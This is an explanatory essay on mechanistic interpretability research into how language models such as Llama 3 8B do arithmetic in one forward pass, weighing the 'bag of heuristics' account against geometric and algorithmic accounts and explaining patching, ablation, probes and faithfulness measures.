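# How neural networks compute with many overlapping heuristics, and how such computation can be explained

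## How a language model produces an arithmetic answer and how a proposed mechanism is tested

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Given "226 - 68 =", a reasonably capable one predicts "158". Training adjusted billions of numerical weights until the network's predictions were good, and those weights contain whatever procedure yields 158, since no programmer wrote a subtraction routine. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover such procedures. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's usual method, in which researchers break a network into parts, propose a role for each part, and test the proposal.

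Arithmetic suits this work because answers are easy to check and people already know several procedures for producing them. Researchers who looked for the procedure inside language models have described it in different ways. Some report a large collection of simple rules, or heuristics, each of which raises the scores of a few candidate answers. Others report that the network places numbers on circles and combines their angles. Both groups describe the network's parts in the same way and use much the same tests.

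All of this concerns a single forward pass, one run of the network from input to next-token prediction, without written working or tools. Most of the evidence comes from models with up to about eight billion weights and from very small networks trained on one task. Current assistants often write out their working or call a calculator, so we can't tell from their success at mathematics which of these mechanisms they use.

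### From the prompt to a score for every answer

A separate program cuts text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, and a language model receives these tokens instead of characters. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, each number from 0 to 999 is one token, so "226 - 68 =" is four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The answer, 158, is also one token, so the model must produce all three digits at once. The limit is lower in two older open models of similar size, at 361 for GPT-J and 557 for Pythia-6.9B, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), whose *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* is the source of the prompt, caution that a model that takes in one digit at a time might work differently.

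At each of the four positions the model keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector begins as a stored representation of the token. Each layer then computes something and adds the result:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

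Attention heads move information from one position to another. They are necessary here because the model predicts the answer from the vector at the equals sign, which initially contains no information about 226 or 68. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found one head that copies from the first number, one from the operator and one from the second number. An MLP, the feed-forward block in each layer, works on each position separately.

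After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is that token's logit, or score. The model then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If 158 had a logit of 20, 157 had 18 and all other tokens had far lower logits, 158 would get a probability of about 88%.

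Some models are too weak at arithmetic to be useful for this. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 96% of sums and 88% of differences with numbers of up to two digits. Qwen-2.5 0.5B answered 37% and 29% correctly, and GPT-2 Small got almost no sums right.

### What one neuron contributes

An MLP contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the incoming vector, its activation, and has one fixed output vector. The MLP's output is the sum of these output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation:

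MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

The vector vᵢ is the same for every prompt, so only aᵢ changes. A logit is a dot product, and dot products distribute over sums, so neuron i adds aᵢ × (vᵢ · e) to the logit of a token whose stored vector is e. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) used this split to study neurons one at a time. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

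| Neuron | Activation on "226 - 68 =" | Push on 148 | Push on 158 | Push on 159 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.0 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 3.0 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Neither A nor B singles out 158, yet 158 wins. Nikankin and colleagues argue that real models answer in roughly this way.

Real output vectors favour meaningful groups of tokens more than random vectors do. Geva and colleagues asked annotators to look for patterns in the 30 tokens that each sampled vector favoured most. In a model trained on Wikipedia text, the annotators tied 55.1% of those tokens to a recognisable concept, against 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%, so most of the tokens favoured by real vectors fitted no concept that the annotators could see. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a single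 neuron may also respond to several unrelated things. The sum above covers only a neuron's direct effect on the final scores and leaves out whatever later layers do with its output.

### Swapping and deleting activations

Activation patching is the main tool for finding which parts of the model matter. A researcher runs the model on a second prompt, say "21 + 17 =", and saves the activation of every component. The researcher then runs "226 - 68 =" but overwrites the activation of one component, such as the MLP in layer 20 at the equals sign, with its saved value, and records how the output changes. Repeating this for every component shows which ones are important.

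Suppose the patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.80 to 0.40 and raises that of 38, the answer to the other prompt, from 0.01 to 0.05. Nikankin and colleagues score a patch with a measure from Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, which averages two relative changes:

½ × [(0.05 − 0.01) / 0.01 + (0.80 − 0.40) / 0.40] = ½ × (4 + 1) = 2.5

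Most of that 2.5 comes from a small increase in a very small starting value. The measure is useful for ranking components, but it is a poor estimate of how much each one contributes. Nikankin and colleagues also applied it to logits, and the same components ranked highest.

Patching can also run in the other direction. Kantamneni and Tegmark insert an activation from the run with the right answer into a run on a different sum, and measure how far the right answer's logit recovers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Disrupting the run with the right answer tests whether a component is necessary, while restoring that answer in the other run tests whether the component is sufficient. A component near the output may pass the sufficiency test on its own because everything before it has already fed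 into its value. A component that contributes to the answer may still fail the necessity test if another component duplicates it. A later section covers this problem.

The choice of second prompt matters as much, because patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts. If the first prompt is "226 - 68 =", swapping in "226 + 68 =" isolates the operator, while swapping in "230 - 72 =" changes both numbers but leaves the answer at 158. Stolfo and colleagues tested GPT-J with pairs of questions that shared an answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, and pairs that did not. The MLPs at layers 19 and 20 above the final token had a large effect when the answers differed and a much smaller one when they were the same. The same attention layers mattered most in both cases. They concluded that attention carries the operands to the end of the prompt and that the late MLPs supply the result.

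Ablation removes a component's contribution without using a second prompt. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5.0 on "226 - 68 =" and 4.0 on average, and adds 0.4 to the logit of 158 per unit of activation. Zero ablation lowers that logit by 2.0, and mean ablation lowers it by only 0.4. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean ablation deletes what varies across the prompts and keeps what is constant. Whatever makes the model produce a number rather than a word is constant across arithmetic prompts, so mean ablation keeps it, but zero ablation may destroy it. Setting activations to zero can also put the network into states that it never reaches in normal use.

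A component can affect the logits directly or through later components. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrow this distinction from medicine. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect. Suppose patching one MLP lowers the logit of 158 by 3.0, but by only 1.0 when the researcher lets the change reach the logits directly and not through later layers. The total effect is 3.0, the direct effect is 1.0, and the indirect effect is the remaining 2.0. Kantamneni and Tegmark use the terms this way, but Stolfo and colleagues call the whole 3.0 the "indirect effect" because they treat the component as the intermediate step between input and output.

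### Reading a vector without changing it

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read some fact off the network's internal vectors. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for every layer and position in Llama 3 8B, each choosing among 1,000 possible answers. The probes could recover the answer with high accuracy only at the equals sign's position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward. A researcher can use this result to decide where to look for the step that creates 158, but it does not prove that the model uses the information the probe finds. Vig and colleagues object more generally that a probe's success is a correlation. For example, a vector may contain the information that 226 is even although no later layer uses that fact.

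The logit lens needs no training. It takes a vector from the middle of the network, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's own final step, which gives a score for every token. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, which shows GPT-2 refining its best guess from layer to layer. The lens often gave nonsense at early layers, and nostalgebraist warns that it captures only part of what a vector contains. Researchers can also apply the lens to a single neuron's output vector, which gives the per-unit pushes in the table above, such as 0.5 for neuron A on 158.

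### Faithfulness

Once patching has picked out the important components, the researcher has a candidate circuit, a subset of the network that should reproduce its behaviour on the task. Faithfulness measures how much of the full network's performance remains when only the circuit is left working. Nikankin and colleagues mean-ablate everything outside the circuit, divide the correct answer's logit by the highest logit of any token, and compute

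F = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

where "nothing" is the same ratio with every component mean-ablated. Suppose the circuit gives 158 a logit of 18.4 when the highest logit is 20, a ratio of 0.92. The full model's ratio is 1, because 158 is its top answer, and the ratio for nothing is 0.20. Then F = 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90.

That circuit gets the subtraction wrong because another token has the logit of 20, so a high score on this measure does not guarantee that the circuit answers correctly. For Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues report an average score of 0.96 across the four basic operations. Their circuit keeps every MLP and drops most attention heads, so we can learn little from this score about what happens inside the MLPs. They also built and tested the circuit only on prompts that the model answers correctly. This is common practice, but it means that the model's mistakes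 have to be analyzed separately.

Other versions of the formula substitute a different quantity, often the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. Mueller and colleagues observe that "faithfulness" covers two aims, finding what helps performance and describing what the model does. A circuit that leaves out a component working against the right answer can score above 1, which is good for the first aim but a flaw for the second. The score also depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues re-tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that picks the right name to finish a sentence, with a published score of 87%. When they ablated the connections between components instead of the components, the median score was well over 100%.

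Another doubt is whether a circuit is specific to the task it was found for. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, in five models. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a different method of finding circuits. Circuits of single neurons were far more specific to their task, but they varied from prompt to prompt. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt. This variation would be expected if different sums used different rules, though noise in the search for circuits could also produce it.

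### Numbers as points on a circle

The geometric accounts began with modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number n. On a clock, n is 12, so 9 + 5 makes 2. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for n = 113. The trained network got nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers can inspect a network this small much more fully than a language model.

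To place a number a on a circle, give it the two coordinates

(cos(2πka/n), sin(2πka/n))

The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the point goes around the circle as a runs from 0 to n. At frequency 1, the 113 numbers are in their ordinary order. At frequency 14, each step covers 14/113 of a turn, about 45 degrees, so 8 lands almost on top of 0. Numbers that are close together at one frequency may be far apart at another. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and the sum wraps around automatically because a full turn leads back to the start.

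Ordinary whole numbers do not wrap around, so for language models researchers specify a period T, the count of numbers in one turn of a circle, and give each number a the coordinates cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T). With T = 10, a number's position depends only on its last digit. In the problem 226 − 68, the number 226 is at 216 degrees, with coordinates (−0.81, −0.59), and 68 is at 288 degrees, with coordinates (0.31, −0.95). Subtracting the angles gives −72 degrees, which is the same direction as 288 degrees, the position of every number that ends in 8. A circle with T = 100 narrows the answer to numbers that end in 58, and choosing 158 over 58 or 258 requires information about the answer's size.

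## What separates an algorithm, a heuristic and a lookup table

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic with "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" but with a bag of heuristics. Whether they are right depends partly on what "algorithm", "memorization" and "heuristic" mean. Some definitions of "algorithm" include lookup tables and heuristics, and some sets of simple rules never give a wrong answer.

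### Definitions

A lookup table stores an answer for every input and only has to find the right one. A table of all sums up to 999 needs 500,500 entries, one of which gives 226 for 158 + 68. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, now called Blockhead, a machine that seems intelligent because it looks up every reply in an enormous table. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that sceptics picture language models as approximations of Blockhead. A network can also contain much smaller tables. A lookup feature responds to a particular combination of inputs, such as the last digits 6 and 9, and supplies the stored result, here a last digit of 5.

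In everyday use, a heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually works. In research on arithmetic, it is a rule that detects a simple pattern in the input and raises the scores of the answers compatible with that pattern. Such a rule can be completely reliable without identifying the answer. For example, the difference between two even numbers is always even, so a rule that favours even answers to 226 − 68 is never wrong, but it leaves 500 candidates below 1,000. In a bag of heuristics, many such rules add their contributions in no fixed order, and no rule is enough alone. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a post on LessWrong, uses the word more broadly for any simple, local function, including a lookup that goes from the Eiffel Tower to Paris.

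*Position* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of an algorithm as "a finite set of rules or operations for transforming inputs into outputs". Donald Knuth's textbook *The Art of Computer Programming* adds that the procedure must end and each step must be exact and simple enough to do with pencil and paper. The table of 500,500 sums meets all these conditions, and so does a bag of heuristics, since a forward pass is a fixed list of simple numerical operations.

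Anyone who denies that a model uses an algorithm must therefore be using the word in a narrower sense. That sense could plausibly require an algorithm to be correct on its whole domain, to have ordered steps that pass on intermediate results, or to have a description that stays short as the inputs grow.

Schoolbook addition is an algorithm. To add 158 and 68, you start with the units, where 8 + 8 = 16, so you write 6 and carry 1. In the tens column, 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, so you write 2 and carry 1 again. The hundreds column gives 1 + 1 = 2, and the answer is 226. Each carry is an intermediate result that the next column needs, so the units have to come before the tens. The same instructions work for numbers of any length. People who follow them also rely on a memorised table of 100 one-digit sums, so a procedure can use stored answers and still be an algorithm.

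### Four rules that vote

Suppose four rules respond to 226 − 68, and each gives one point to every answer that satisfies the rule. The first resembles a neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, and the last is invented for illustration.

| Rule | 158 | 168 | 178 | 188 | Top scorers without this rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 34 numbers: 8, 38, 68, … 998 |
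| Even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 158 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 152, 158, 164, 170, 176 |
| Leaves remainder 2 on division by 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 158, 168, 178 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | |

Each rule can be applied without completing the subtraction. Rounding 226 − 68 to 230 − 70 gives 160, which suggests the range of the answer. The answer is even because both numbers are even, and its last digit is 8 because 16 − 8 = 8. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 1 for 226 and 2 for 68, so the answer's remainder is 1 − 2 = −1, which is equivalent to 2.

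The answer 158 wins with four points. Dropping the remainder rule produces a tie among 158, 168 and 178. Dropping the "even" rule does not change the answer, because every number that ends in 8 is even. But if the "ends in 8" rule had already failed, the "even" rule would cut the leading candidates from ten to five. A researcher who removed one rule at a time would miss this and conclude that the "even" rule has no effect.

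The four rules produce only one answer, but a set of 47 could subtract any pair with a result from 0 to 999. It would need 34 rules for ranges of 30 numbers each, 10 for last digits and 3 for remainders. If each rule responded exactly when it should, only the right answer would get three points.

However, the ranges would have to be exact. "Between 150 and 180" covers 31 numbers if it includes both ends, so a problem whose answer is 150 would end in a tie between 150 and 180. Telling 179 from 180 also takes as much precision as the subtraction itself. A network that estimated size only roughly would make mistakes near the edge of each range.

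### An exact algorithm made of simple tests

Remainders alone can identify a number, without any range rule. The Chinese remainder theorem applies to divisors that share no common factor, such as 7 and 13. Since 7 × 13 = 91, it guarantees that each number from 0 to 90 has a different pair of remainders when divided by 7 and 13.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) uses the example of a number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Below 91, only 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88 meet the second condition. Divided by 7, these leave remainders of 3, 2, 1, 0, 6, 5 and 4, so only 10 meets both conditions.

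Because 91 = 7 × 13, you can add 60 and 41 modulo 91 by working with their remainders on division by 7 and by 13 separately. Divided by 7, the two numbers leave 4 and 6, which add up to 10, or 3 modulo 7. Divided by 13, they leave 8 and 2, which add up to 10. The only number from 0 to 90 with remainders 3 and 10 is 10, which matches the direct calculation, 101 − 91 = 10.

McCracken and colleagues explain how neurons could do this. There is one neuron for each possible remainder, which makes 20 in this case: 7 for division by 7 and 13 for division by 13. Each neuron is active only when the sum has its remainder, and it then raises the score of every answer with that remainder. Two neurons raise the score of the right answer and at most one raises the score of any other answer, so the right answer always has the highest score. A full lookup table for the same task has 8,281 entries.

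These 20 neurons fit the definition of a bag of heuristics. Each detects a simple pattern, none is enough on its own, and their contributions add up in no fixed order. Yet together they carry out an exact algorithm, so a network that adds up the outputs of many simple rules may still be running an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks trained on modular addition use an approximate version of the theorem.

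### Which properties a bag of heuristics lacks

Accuracy alone does not show whether a system uses an algorithm. A complete lookup table is correct on its whole domain, and a person who uses schoolbook addition sometimes forgets a carry. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the errors of Llama 3 8B with the robustness of an algorithm, but Hill's *What an algorithm is* (2016) gives an account of algorithms that does not depend on correctness.

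Correctness also depends on what the system is supposed to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* explains that a program is correct when it meets its specification. Nobody wrote a specification for a language model's arithmetic, and the nearest thing to one is the training objective, which rewards predicting text.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that shows the effect of this objective. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A procedure that simply counted should not do so much better on 30. The pattern of errors is thus more informative than the error rate, though it can be ambiguous. For example, forgetting the first carry in 158 + 68 gives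 216, which is 10 too low, but the four-rule vote without its remainder rule can also be off by 10.

Whether steps must happen in order is an even weaker test of whether something is an algorithm. The remainder tests modulo 91 can run in any order, or all at once, and still form an algorithm. The bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe also has some order. Some of its neurons respond to a pattern in both numbers and directly promote the matching answers. Others respond to only one number and often supply an intermediate result, a feature that later layers use. The bag seems to lack a long chain of steps like carrying, in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

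The length of the description separates the cases best. Each extra digit makes a table of sums about 100 times larger, while schoolbook addition needs no new instructions. The remainder method needs a few more rules. The divisors 3, 5, 7 and 11 require 26 rules and cover 1,155 numbers, and including 13 brings the total to 39 rules and 15,015 numbers. One short instruction generates all of these rules: add prime divisors to the list until their product exceeds the largest possible sum. Nikankin and colleagues sort neurons into types they defined by inspection, and they offer no comparable instruction that would generate the whole collection.

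This test is hard to apply to a single forward pass, because only finitely many problems have numbers that fit in single tokens, and a lookup table could match any procedure on all of them. A practical substitute is to test the network on problems absent from its training, which a table of memorised examples could not answer. Nanda and colleagues' small modular-addition network passes this second test easily. Beckmann and Queloz add that the internal complexity of such networks typically falls when they move from memorising to generalising, as expected if a shorter procedure replaces a long list. It is much harder to establish which sums were absent from the training of a language model, because the training text is so vast.

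### One system at two levels

"Heuristic" and "algorithm" may also answer different questions. In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that a full explanation of an information-processing system covers three levels: the computational level (what the system computes and why), the algorithmic level (the representations and procedure it uses), and the implementation level (the physical parts that carry out the procedure).

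Marr illustrated his three levels of analysis with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices, and the total doesn't depend on the order of the items. At the algorithmic level, it may add decimal digits from right to left, carrying as needed. At the implementation level, the digits may be stored as positions of a metal wheel or as electrical states in a circuit.

Ku and colleagues apply the same levels to language models and place the study of artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level. On this view, a list of neurons that respond to ranges and remainders describes how the network carries out a procedure, but not what the procedure is. For example, someone who studied the 20 neurons for addition modulo 91 one at a time would correctly report 20 simple rules, and someone who saw how the neurons fit together would also be correct to report the Chinese remainder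 theorem.

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* similarly suggests that a network might use heuristics to carry out search and planning. The post also acknowledges a serious weakness in this idea, which is that almost anything can count as a collection of heuristics if the bag can be any size. It therefore says an explanation should include no more heuristics than necessary, and people should be able to understand how they work together. The word "algorithm" needs a similar restriction, because its usual definition covers a table of half a million sums. *AlgoTrace* (2025) proposes a causal one, that a researcher should be able to induce each basic step of an algorithm by intervening on the model, though it acknowledges that these steps might break down into smaller ones.

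Eberle and colleagues want researchers to start from candidate algorithms and test for them. In their trial, they described a set of connected rooms to Llama 3.1 8B and asked whether a path led to a goal room. One candidate was breadth-first search, which checks every room one step away before any room two steps away. The other was depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next. They assumed that each layer performs one step, and identified the step by finding the two rooms whose internal vectors were most similar. On average, only 18% of the steps matched breadth-first search in sequence, and 24% matched depth-first search. A model with 70 billion weights didn't match either search closely. These results are evidence that neither model runs either search at one step per layer, but the test could easily have missed a procedure that examined several paths at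 once.

A model may also use different procedures for different inputs. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) examined how language models predict sequences generated by hidden Markov models, which are systems that move at random between unseen states. The language models used different algorithmic representations for different kinds of sequence. Some early layers contained information that matched a known algorithm, but later computation bypassed it. The earlier caution about probes therefore applies to whole algorithms too, since a model can contain information that matches an algorithm without using it.

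For arithmetic, the two-level reading has to predict something that a list of neurons doesn't. If a network used remainders on division by 3, it should have neurons for remainders 0 and 1 as well as 2, and damaging these neurons should change the answer 158 to answers such as 168 or 178. If the neurons were an irregular mixture without this pattern, the list itself might be the shortest explanation.

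## Evidence that language models do arithmetic with many simple neuron rules

Most of the evidence for the bag of heuristics comes from experiments that Nikankin and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They studied four models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each problem combined two whole numbers from 0 to 300 using one of the four basic operations, and the answer had to be a single token. Division kept only the whole part of the result, so the right answer to 45 ÷ 4 was 11.

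The models differ widely in how often they answer such problems correctly:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

Half of the division problems have the answer 0, which makes the two weaker models look better at division than they are. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the mechanism only on problems that a model answered correctly, so their account of subtraction in Pythia-6.9B is based on 4% of the problems. They describe Llama 3 8B in most detail and report similar patterns in the other three models.

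### From layers to single neurons

In 2023, Stolfo and colleagues had already traced the route from attention to the late MLPs in GPT-J and three other models. In GPT-J, the late MLPs at the last position accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLPs, on a logarithmic scale, when the two prompts had different answers, and 4.4% when the answers were the same. The experiment did not show how the MLPs turn two numbers into a result.

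This route is consistent with either an algorithm or a bag of heuristics. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a layer-by-layer account of addition in Llama 3 8B, lists it among the evidence for an algorithm. But a bag of heuristics also requires both numbers to be in the same place before any rule can respond to their sum.

Nikankin and colleagues began with the same kind of patching, using 100 problems for each operation. Most MLPs mattered, but very few attention heads did. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, with an average faithfulness of 0.97. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90. Three of the heads, which copy the two numbers and the operator, served all four operations. To check that each head carries information only about the token it copies, the researchers cut off all earlier attention into that token's position, and the circuit worked just as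 well.

Some neurons in the first layer's MLP respond to useful properties of each number before the model combines the two. One neuron responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8. The circuit needed only about 1% of the neurons in this layer.

The answer becomes readable at the last position from layer 16 onward, so the researchers patched every neuron in the later MLPs one at a time. A few had large effects. The circuit remained highly faithful when the researchers kept only the top 200 neurons in each of these 16 layers, about 1.5% of each layer, and mean-ablated the rest. That leaves 3,200 neurons for each operation.

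Overlap figures from Nikankin and colleagues suggest that fewer of each operation's important neurons are unique to it than the roughly 45% they report. They listed 3,200 important neurons for each operation. For an average pair of operations, the neurons on both lists made up 54% of all the neurons on either list. About 2,240 neurons must then be on both lists, so an operation shares about 70% of its important neurons with another operation on average, and at most about 30% can be unique to it. The 45% seems to be the share of the combined list that only one of the two operations uses.

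### What the neurons respond to

For each of these neurons, the researchers drew a grid with the first number on one axis and the second on the other, and coloured each square by the neuron's activation. Many grids showed a simple pattern, such as regular stripes or a diagonal band. They then used the logit lens to see which numbers the neuron's output vector made more likely.

Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron a direct heuristic if it responds to both numbers and promotes the matching answers, such as the neuron for subtraction answers between 150 and 180. Indirect heuristics respond to only one number and feed later layers, so their output vectors often don't promote any sensible answer. For example, one neuron in layer 16 responds to small numbers in addition problems, but the numbers it promotes most include 922, 169 and 322.

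Nikankin and colleagues sorted the patterns into five types:

| Type | What the neuron responds to | Example from Llama 3 8B | Among the numbers it favours most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or answer within an interval | Sums from 240 to 270 | 254, 255, 253 |
| Modulo | A number or answer with a certain remainder | Products that are multiples of 13 | 585, 936, 546 |
| Pattern | Certain digits in certain places | Sums with 6 in the tens place | 164, 163, 464 |
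| Identical operands | Two equal numbers | Subtracting a number from itself | 0 |
| Multi-result | A few unrelated answers, in division only | Quotients of 1, 2, 7 or 8 | 8, 7 |

The neuron for multiples of 13 responds when the first number, the second number or the product is a multiple of 13. The ten numbers it favours most are all multiples of 13. Few people would use such a rule to multiply, and it helps with only a small share of problems.

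### How a neuron gets its label

Sorting thousands of neurons by eye would be slow and subjective, so the researchers wrote a program to match neurons to rules. One rule for addition is "the first number is even". Of the 301 × 301 = 90,601 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 300, 45,451 have an even first number. To test a neuron for this rule, the program ranks all the problems by the neuron's activation and takes the top 45,451. If at least 60% of these have an even first number, the program labels the neuron with the rule.

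For a direct heuristic, the program first multiplies each activation by the output vector's score for the correct answer, so the ranking reflects how much the neuron helps with each problem, not just how active it is.

This procedure gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation. The rest had no pattern that the researchers could recognize. The 60% threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron that responded at random would score about 50% on "the first number is even", because half of all problems fit that rule, so a slight preference for even numbers is enough to reach the threshold. A random neuron would score only about 10% on "the first number ends in 8", so that label is much stronger evidence.

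The program also tries many rules, and a neuron can match several of them. For remainders alone, it tests 11 divisors with a total of 83 possible remainders, and it applies each remainder to the first number, the second number and the answer, which makes 249 rules. However, the test does not accept everything. The researchers dropped 12, 14 and most larger divisors because no neuron matched them.

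Nobody knows the true role of each neuron, so the researchers estimated by hand how many false matches and missed matches each threshold produced, and chose 60% on that basis. They acknowledge that people defined the categories and that the model may divide up the problem differently. An unlabelled neuron may follow a rule that no one thought of, and some labels may only roughly describe what their neurons do.

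### Removing neurons by rule and by problem

Two knockout experiments tested whether the labels reflect how the model gets its answers. In the first, the researchers picked a rule, set every neuron with that label to zero, and compared accuracy on 100 problems that fit the rule with accuracy on 100 that did not. Accuracy on the problems that fit fell from 95% to 66% on average, and it usually fell less on the others.

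The model still solved most of the problems that fit the rule, and Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons don't respond to every problem their rule should cover, so removing them doesn't affect the problems they miss. Each problem also fits several rules, and the remaining rules may be enough to keep the right answer ahead, as in the four-rule vote without its "even" rule. A neuron with several labels is removed in several of the tests, which makes the comparison somewhat less clear.

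The second experiment selected neurons to remove based on each problem. The researchers found all the rules that applied to a problem and removed the neurons that matched them best, up to a fixed number. For 226 − 68, the rules include "the first number is even" and "the answer is between 150 and 180". As a comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose rules did not apply. Removing the matching neurons lowered accuracy far more in all four models. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

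This is good evidence that the model does not simply memorize each problem. If it did, we could not tell from a neuron's behaviour on other problems whether a given problem depends on it. The result also shows that the important neurons are not interchangeable. But some of the damage from removing direct heuristics should occur under almost any theory, because the program labels them partly by how much they help the right answer.

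A more serious difficulty is that a geometric procedure could produce the same results. Suppose the model adds last digits by combining angles on a circle with a period of 10. Some neurons would then respond most strongly to sums that end in 8, and their output vectors would favour 158, 168 and other numbers ending in 8. The program would label them as last-digit rules. Removing them would reduce accuracy more on problems whose answers end in 8 than on other problems, as the bag of heuristics predicts. The knockouts therefore support the claim that the neurons follow these rules, but they don't show whether the rules are parts of a more orderly procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for instance, describe addition in two of the same four models as a procedure on a helix.

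### Wrong answers and earlier stages of training

If a model produces an answer by combining many rules, it could get a problem wrong because too few rules apply or because the rules that apply contribute too little to the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more neurons whose rules matched the problem, on average, which is evidence against the first explanation. But the neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly weaker on those problems, which fits the second.

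The difference was small, and the comparison leaves out the competing answers. If the total push toward the right answer is 12, the model is correct when the closest competing answer has 11 but wrong when it has 13. To explain a particular mistake, researchers would also need to know which neurons raised the score of the answer the model gave.

The researchers also asked whether the rules replaced some earlier mechanism during training. The developers of Pythia-6.9B saved copies of the model throughout its training, so the researchers could repeat the experiment on copies from step 23,000, when the model first did reasonably well at arithmetic, to the last step, 143,000. The final set of rules formed gradually. In the earlier copies, the neurons that already had their final labels accounted for an average of 79% of the effect of all the heuristic neurons, and the others became less important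 over time. In every copy, removing the neurons that matched a problem severely damaged the model's performance on it.

On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues conclude from this history that an additional, algorithm-based mechanism is "unlikely", but the evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The history begins only after the model had learned some arithmetic, so an earlier mechanism could have formed and disappeared before step 23,000. Pythia-6.9B also gets most additions and nearly all subtractions wrong even at the end of training, which makes it a poor model in which to look for a good algorithm. The knockouts also have the same ambiguity at every training step, because knocking out neurons in a geometric procedure could give the same results.

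### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

All of these problems used bare symbols, such as "226 - 68 =". If a model used different rules whenever the wording changed, the bag of heuristics would describe little more than one prompt format. Stolfo and colleagues checked this early on in GPT-J by comparing problems written with numerals and with number words. For each format, they ranked the 4,096 entries of one MLP's output vector by their effect on the answer, then compared the top 400. Half of the entries were on both lists, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The overlap with a task that only required finding a number in the prompt was 22% to 23%.

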